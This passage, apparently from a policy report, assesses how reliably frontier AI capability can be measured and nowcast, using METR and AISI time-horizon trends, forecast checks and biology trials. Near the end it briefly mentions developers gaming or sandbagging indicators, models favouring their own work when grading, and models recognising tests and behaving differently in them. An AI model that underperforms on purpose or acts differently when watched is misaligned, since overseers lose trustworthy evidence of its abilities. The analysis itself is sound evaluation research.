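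Marshall and colleagues also point out that a strict model offers limited protection if an equally capable one will answer the same question. DeepSeek-V3.1, the most permissive model in the study, answered 379 of the 398 high-risk prompts. To judge the risk to the public, a government would need to know both what each model can do and how readily it answers such prompts.

### Published findings about earlier models

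Governments and companies also draw on general research about what AI models can and cannot do. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, checked how well such research lasts. They chose 50 widely cited findings and repeated each experiment on 20 models that eight developers had released between July 2024 and September 2026.

For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the results by the models' release dates, and used it to estimate how strong the effect would be in a model released at the end of September 2026. They then compared this with the original:

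e = effect in September 2026 / effect in the original paper

An e of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was originally, and 0 means it has disappeared. Queen and Zou counted a finding as expired if e was 0.2 or lower. In a 2023 study, for example, 55% of the references ChatGPT gave were fake. If that rate is the effect, the finding expires once the trend line falls to 11%.

By this measure, 22 of the 50 findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight had persisted and three had become stronger. Most of the expired findings concerned tasks that models used to do badly, such as arithmetic in unusual number systems or finding a fact in the middle of a long document. Findings about preferences and judgement lasted longer. For example, models' tendency to favour their own work when grading answers has become stronger.

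Queen and Zou compared newer models with older ones and did not follow any single model over time, so their study measures change at the frontier and in the wider market, not gains by one tested model. The 44% figure is therefore not the share of models that improved after their tests. The 2023 version of ChatGPT would presumably still invent references if someone ran it today, but the general claim that language models do this went out of date.

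Its results are still relevant to safety decisions. Most of the expired findings were that language models could not do something, and an official who reads such a finding may assume it applies to current models. But the 50 findings are not a random sample of research. Famous failures attract attention, and developers have a reason to fix them. A finding can also count as expired when some individual models still show a strong effect. Vulnerability to jailbreaks had weakened but not expired, so not every old warning about AI is obsolete.

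Slow publication adds to the problem. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, cites an April 2026 study in *PLOS One* that found doctoral students did better than generative AI on some kinds of exam question. The researchers had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The study may be sound, but its conclusion applies to a model that few readers would still be using.

### Which gains a margin could have covered

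The larger gains from scaffolds and token budgets would have far exceeded a typical margin. On the maths benchmark in the earlier example, a margin for a fivefold increase in training computation was about 6 points, and one for a twentyfold increase was about 11. METR's 8-point gain from scaffolding in 2024 falls between the two. The gains of 28 and 36 points from changing the scaffold are much larger, as is AISI's illustration of a 25-point gain from a larger token budget. Points on different tests are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

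However, better testing would have found most of those large gains at the time. Where researchers started from a good scaffold, as METR did in 2026, switching to another added little or nothing. This supports the view that a careful test with a modest margin can be enough, at least for improvements that outsiders make to ordinary software skills over a few months. But a developer cannot use a margin to make up for a poor test. For example, a company that tested GPT-5.4 only with CORE-Agent would have needed a margin of 44 points.

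The evidence favours retesting a model after its developer changes it, for example through further training or a new filter. Newer models from other companies need their own tests, because neither adding a margin to the old model's results nor retesting it shows what the new ones can do.

Research on this question lacks a long-running test of one model. Researchers could take a model with published weights, which nobody can alter or withdraw, and test it every three months on the same dangerous-capability tasks. Each time, they would run it once with the original scaffold and budget, to check that the test itself had not changed, and once with the best methods then available. After a year or two, they would know how many points a model typically gains per month, and developers could base their margins on that figure.

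Such a test would need many more attempts than most of the existing ones. To have a good chance (80%) of detecting a difference between two success rates, researchers need roughly

n = 16 × p(1 − p) / δ²

attempts for each, where p is the average success rate and δ is the difference they want to detect. For a difference of 10 points around a success rate of 50%, this comes to 400 attempts for each set-up. With only ten attempts each, they could reliably detect only a difference of about 60 points. At AISI's average of $10 per attempt, 800 attempts would cost about $8,000, which is affordable for a government institute or a large developer. The attempts would have to cover many different tasks, though, because repeating a few tasks reveals little about the rest. Designing those tasks, and finding the best current scaffold each time, would cost much more than the computing.

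A second gap concerns people who have a model's weights. METR's 2024 experiment used only limited fine-tuning, and the later scaffold studies did not change the weights. A government that had stolen a model could combine fine-tuning with better tools and a large budget, and there is little public evidence on how large the combined gains would be. Evidence is also lacking in biology, where the repeated tests measure whether a model refuses to answer. Most of the evidence on gains in ability comes from cyber tasks, programming and general research, so a developer choosing a margin for biological weapons has to use a figure from another field.

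## How far a real-time estimate of AI capability can be trusted

A nowcast of frontier AI capability will mislead officials if it assumes the wrong rate of progress, or if the quickly available evidence it uses does not track the danger they care about. Researchers have published enough estimates and forecasts since March 2025 to check for both problems, although the record is still short.

### AISI's estimates for cyber tasks

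AISI's estimated doubling time for cyber tasks fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. By May, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

Suppose an official had projected the November result six months ahead at the November growth rate, but capability grew at the February rate. The time horizon would have doubled 1.28 times, and the projection would have included 0.75 of those doublings. Using the November result unchanged would have missed all 1.28. Even with a badly wrong growth rate, the nowcast would have removed more than half of the error.

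A nowcast with a realistic uncertainty range would also have allowed for a miss of this size. The shortfall here is 0.53 doublings, which is within one standard deviation (0.6 doublings) for six months of progress in the invented example of a nowcast. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are harder to assess because AISI's tasks were too easy to show how far ahead of the trend these models were.

Fitting a time-horizon curve requires the model to fail some tasks. If b, the steepness in the curve's formula, is 1, a 50% horizon of 24 hours gives a 67% chance of solving a 12-hour task, the longest in AISI's suite. A horizon of 240 hours gives 95%, and one of 2,400 hours gives 99.5%. When a model solves every task, a longer horizon always fits the results better, so the data set a lower limit on the horizon but give no best estimate.

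Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that AISI rated at 8 hours or more, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Six tasks are too few to measure either model's ability precisely. If they were a random sample of cyber tasks of that length, a model able to solve only 61% of such tasks would have a 5% chance of solving all six. AISI also has few human timings for these tasks, so their true lengths are uncertain.

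AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens per task keeps the horizon measurable but may also make progress look slower than it is, because the cap holds newer models back more than older ones. With a larger token budget, the doubling time might well be shorter than 4.7 months.

AISI checked whether its February estimate depended on any single model by leaving out one model at a time, which gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is somewhat reassuring, but the range does not cover the full uncertainty, since AISI's own estimate three months earlier was far outside it.

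### METR's estimates for software tasks

METR's doubling time has also become shorter. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and other METR researchers (2025) noted that the original seven-month trend might have accelerated in 2024. In August 2025, the blogger ryan_greenblatt calculated a doubling time of about 135 days for 2025 alone, compared with 185 days for 2024 (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*). In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

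Some of this change came from new models and some from new tasks. METR's January 2026 update, Time Horizon 1.1, lets readers separate the two effects for the earlier period. METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, more than doubled the number that take people 8 hours or longer, and retested 14 of its 33 models. The table gives the doubling times on each set of tasks.

| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
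|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is the same in both columns partly because METR did not rerun the oldest models and used their original results in both.

For models since 2023, the new tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. The horizon grew 4.6-fold a year on the original tasks and 6.9-fold on the new ones. Very little of this difference reflects new progress, because the two sets of models were mostly the same. METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the trend line steeper. METR believes it drew the new tasks from a slightly different range of difficulty.

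The starting date makes an even bigger difference. On the original tasks, the doubling time falls from 196 days to 109 when the fit starts in 2024 instead of 2019. A steady exponential trend would give about the same doubling time from any starting date, so the drop indicates acceleration. Because these fits use only the original tasks, the acceleration does not depend on the new ones.

The November figure is harder to break down because METR had changed both the models and the tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added some tasks far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter than January's estimate for models since 2023 but longer than its estimate for models since 2024, so it could be described as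 either an acceleration or a slowdown.

METR could run old models on the new tasks to find out how much difference the tasks made. Running the newest models on the old tasks no longer works well, because the older suite cannot measure them accurately. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable.

Analysts should also avoid combining time horizons from different task suites. In January, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes. In November, Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. Combining the two figures would give about 2.3 doublings in roughly a year, or one every five months, which is much slower than METR's estimate. The new tasks have probably changed the level of the whole series, so analysts would need to recalculate the 320-minute figure before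 comparing it with the 27 hours.

### Whether a method could have corrected for the revisions

The three headline revisions, AISI's in February 2026 and METR's in January and November, were all towards faster progress. If estimates regularly move in one direction, forecasters can adjust for this in advance, as economists can when errors in early GDP figures are predictable. But three revisions are very few, and if each were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. They are also not independent, because AISI and METR test many of the same models. All three may reflect one event, the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024.

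Some expectations were too high. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that time horizons might reach 8 hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over 2 hours. The blog post *METR Time Horizons* interpreted the January 2026 update as tenfold growth a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate METR reported in November, so by that measure progress had neither slowed nor sped up since then.

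A nowcast can adjust to such changes if it treats the growth rate as something hidden that also varies over time:

x_t = x_{t−1} + g_{t−1} + u_t

g_t = g_{t−1} + v_t

Here x is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon, g is the monthly growth in x, and u and v are shocks. When a new result is higher than expected, the Kalman filter raises its estimates of both x and g.

Suppose analysts start with a doubling time of 8 months, or 0.125 doublings a month. They expect 0.38 doublings over the next three months, but a full test then shows 0.64. If the filter adds a fifth of the difference to the monthly growth rate, the rate rises to about 0.18, which is a doubling time of 5.6 months. One test would have moved the estimate most of the way from AISI's November figure to its February one.

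A filter this responsive will also overreact to one-time jumps. Anthropic eventually concluded that Mythos Preview was probably such a jump, and a filter that had treated it as permanently faster growth would have overestimated the capability of later models. Analysts have to decide in advance how quickly the growth rate may change, and less than two years of revisions gives them little evidence for that choice.

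Cotra made a similar adjustment by judgement. In January 2026, the long-run trend implied that the best horizon would be somewhat below 20 hours at the end of the year. Because recent progress might have been faster, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. By early March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative because of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate had a very wide confidence interval, so a filter would have given it little weight. The November figure of up to 27 hours is close to Cotra's original median, although METR measured it on different tasks.

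No filter could have predicted that METR would change its tasks. After such a change, someone has to test old models on the new tasks and recalculate the earlier estimates.

### A steadier trend than level

Part of the measured acceleration may come from using human completion time to measure task difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's curve assumes that tasks get harder for AI by the same amount each time the human completion time doubles. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty rises steadily with human time, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises.

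Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed the easier range between GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour in early 2025, so horizons would have grown quickly in that period even if the models' underlying skill was improving at its usual pace. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Today's models are well beyond the easier range, so it cannot explain their recent gains.

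Another weakness is that researchers often estimate how long a person would take on long tasks instead of timing anyone. In the January update, METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at 8 hours or more. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such uncertainty matters and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is good evidence for METR's defenders, who argue that the trend survives most criticisms of the details.

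The horizons themselves were much less stable. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised them by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 equals a little over four months of progress. A government that plans to act when the horizon reaches 32 hours could therefore act four months too early or too late, even if it knows the growth rate exactly. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test.

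### Forecasts of agent scores for early 2026

Doubling times describe the past, and analysts can always refit them. A dated forecast is a stricter test. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, a paper from Apollo Research and the MATS research programme, predicted in February 2025 how well AI agents would do in January 2026. Their method has two steps:

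1. Fit a straight line to the general ability of the best models by release date: ability = c × date + d.
2. Fit an S-shaped curve that turns ability into a benchmark score: score = σ(e × ability + f).

Pimpale and colleagues measured ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the one they prefer. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, so a model gains more for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. The first step used only models that were the best of their time, and the second used all the available models.

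They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For low elicitation, they tested 17 models in a simple scaffold with two command shells and a file editor, and limited each run to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For high elicitation, they added the best results from public leaderboards. The difference was already large in early 2025. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one.

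The forecasts for January 2026 are 54% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the corresponding forecasts are 55% and 66%.

The best model at the start of 2026 was Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Anthropic reported that it scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 6 points below the high-elicitation forecast. With the benchmark team's own minimal scaffold, it scored about 74%, some 20 points above the low-elicitation forecast. On Cybench, Anthropic reported about 82%, 16 points above the high-elicitation forecast. These comparisons are approximate because the set-ups differ from those in the paper.

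Pimpale and colleagues were roughly right about the best software agents, but they underestimated simple agents and hacking. They expected elaborate scaffolds to beat simple ones by 33 points on SWE-bench Verified, but the actual gap was about 7. By then, developers had trained their models to work as agents, so a simple scaffold held the models back less. The forecasters had warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because their method ignored the extra computation reasoning models use when answering.

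They also forecast a score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering, where 1 is the level of a human expert. This is harder to check, because METR has since made RE-Bench part of its time-horizon suite, which produces time horizons instead of an average score. Their best guess for when a model would reach 1 was December 2026, with a 95% range from August 2025 to May 2033. That range reflects the real uncertainty, but few governments could plan around one so wide.

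Nowcasting is easier than forecasting eleven months ahead, because analysts can already see the newest models' scores on quick tests. Pimpale and colleagues measured how much this helps by using data from earlier models to predict later models' benchmark scores. Their typical error was 14.6 percentage points when they knew only a model's release date, 8.0 points when they knew its Chatbot Arena rating, and 6.8 points when they used a summary of its scores on other benchmarks.

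Fresh indicators halved the error, which is the strongest evidence here for nowcasting. But the benchmarks in this check were mainly exam-style questions about mathematics, science and reasoning, and they resembled the indicators. Laboratory trials and attacks on defended networks are much less like those benchmarks or indicators.

### Whether general progress tracks a particular danger

Faster progress in one field may not mean faster progress in another. Epoch AI checked four measures for acceleration and found it in its general capability index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On those three measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, WeirdML, which tests models on unusual machine learning problems, showed no acceleration.

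The three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. This makes it easy to train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a modest acceleration there.

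METR's November tests showed a similar contrast. Models usually matched or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation tasks, according to Kinniment and colleagues. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap may narrow, but a nowcast based on coding could not be used to predict when.

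Data on AI use inside companies raise similar doubts. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from Epoch AI's index with OpenAI's and Google's figures on the work their staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months of progress at METR's latest rate.

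The two kinds of horizon measure different things. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, whereas real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. METR has said repeatedly that an 8-hour horizon does not mean a model can do a professional's day of work. Analysts cannot convert METR's horizon into one for real work by dividing by a fixed ratio, because Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. A correction made in June would already have been too small by October.

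Real-time estimates of AI capability are hardest to trust in biology. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory with 153 people who had little experience (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of tasks. Models already did very well on many written biology questions by then, so an official who had estimated the danger from those scores would probably have expected a clear effect.

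The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. If half of the volunteers had AI and about half of them succeeded at a given task, the trial could reliably have detected only a difference of about 23 percentage points or more. A smaller benefit could still matter if many people were trying to make a weapon.

It also provides little evidence about current models. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 16 points since GPT-5, but analysts cannot convert those points into extra help in a laboratory, because a single trial doesn't show how much the help increases with each point. They would need comparable trials with weaker and stronger models. Without them, a nowcast of biological danger would depend almost entirely on its assumptions.

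### The missing unit of capability

A more basic objection is that capability has no natural unit. A score of 60% on a test is better than 50%, but nobody can say whether going from 60% to 70% is the same improvement as going from 50% to 60%. Epoch AI's index produces evenly spaced units only because it assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve. A different curve could fit about as well and space the models differently. Time horizons have a unit, the hour, but Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch shows that doubling a task's length does not always raise its difficulty by the same amount.

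The choice of scale matters for some decisions and not others. Suppose the best models of three successive years score 140, 150 and 160 on an index, and every 10 points multiplies the time horizon by 8. If the first model has a horizon of 1 hour, the others have horizons of 8 and 64 hours. Progress is constant at 10 points a year on the index, but measured in hours it increases eightfold, from 7 to 56 hours a year. A safety rule that takes effect when the rate of progress doubles would therefore take effect if progress were measured in hours, but not if it were measured in index points.

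Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a rule of this type, so the company's judgment depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale. Anthropic reduces this problem by also asking what caused the improvement, since the cause does not depend on the scale.

A rule based on a fixed level avoids this difficulty. In the same example, a horizon of 32 hours corresponds to an index score of about 157, and the third model is the first to pass that level on both scales. Defenders of nowcasting can fairly reply that most safety thresholds are fixed levels. Officials need to know whether a model can carry out a certain attack, which requires only measures that rank models correctly.

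Even the ranking of models can be wrong if the mix of tests changes. If benchmark designers respond to reasoning models by writing harder mathematics and coding problems, the index will give more and more weight to what those models do best. METR's suite also consists mainly of software tasks, so the two measures may not independently confirm the acceleration they both show in 2024.

### Training towards the indicator

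Developers know which measures people watch. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's researchers published descriptions of the tasks in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of the tasks taking between 1 minute and 16 hours. At the time, only 14 tasks determined the results in an important part of the range, and most were hacking challenges or machine learning problems. A developer could write similar tasks, or pay a data company to write them, and use them to train its next model.

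The score could still be accurate. A model trained on thousands of hacking exercises may really be better at hacking, and a nowcast of cyber risk should then rise. The estimate goes wrong only if the benchmark score rises more than the model's ability to carry out real attacks, as in the last row of the earlier worked example.

METR keeps many of its tasks private and has added many more long ones, so each long task now has less effect on the overall result. Another safeguard would be to keep a few full tests secret and use them only to check the nowcast. If scores on public benchmarks keep rising while results on the secret tests do not, analysts should give the public benchmarks less weight.

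Nowcasting could also change developers' incentives. A high score is good advertising today, but if governments base restrictions on an index, a developer may prefer its model to do badly. It could leave out high scores or put little effort into elicitation. An official index would therefore need scores from outside testers as well as from developers.

### Which dangers suit nowcasting

Nowcasting is best suited to estimating cyberattack capability because computers can score the tests, AISI has results for many models on the same tasks, and cyber ranges provide a fuller test that can be used to correct results from the quick ones. A nowcast can give a reasonable estimate of what the best models can do to a poorly defended network. Without active defenders in the ranges, it is much less reliable for a well-defended one.

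Real-time estimates of AI's ability to automate AI research can be trusted more for some tasks than for others. Evidence arrives quickly for coding and for experiments with a measurable result, and METR's trend for such tasks has held up well. There is very little quick evidence on choosing a research direction or designing a useful test, and progress on these may decide whether AI can replace researchers. Analysts should estimate the two kinds of task separately instead of averaging them.

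Nowcasting works poorly for biological weapons risk, even though that risk depends on AI capability, because researchers have too few laboratory trials to work out how quick test scores relate to trial results. A few more trials with models of different strengths would improve a biology nowcast more than any number of new written questions.

Nowcasting is least suited to estimating the risk that a model will act against its developers' wishes. A capability index estimates what a model can do, but this risk also depends on what the model tends to do. That tendency doesn't necessarily rise steadily with capability, and a change in training can alter it from one version to the next. Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them. At most, a nowcast could indicate how much harm a model could cause if it misbehaved.
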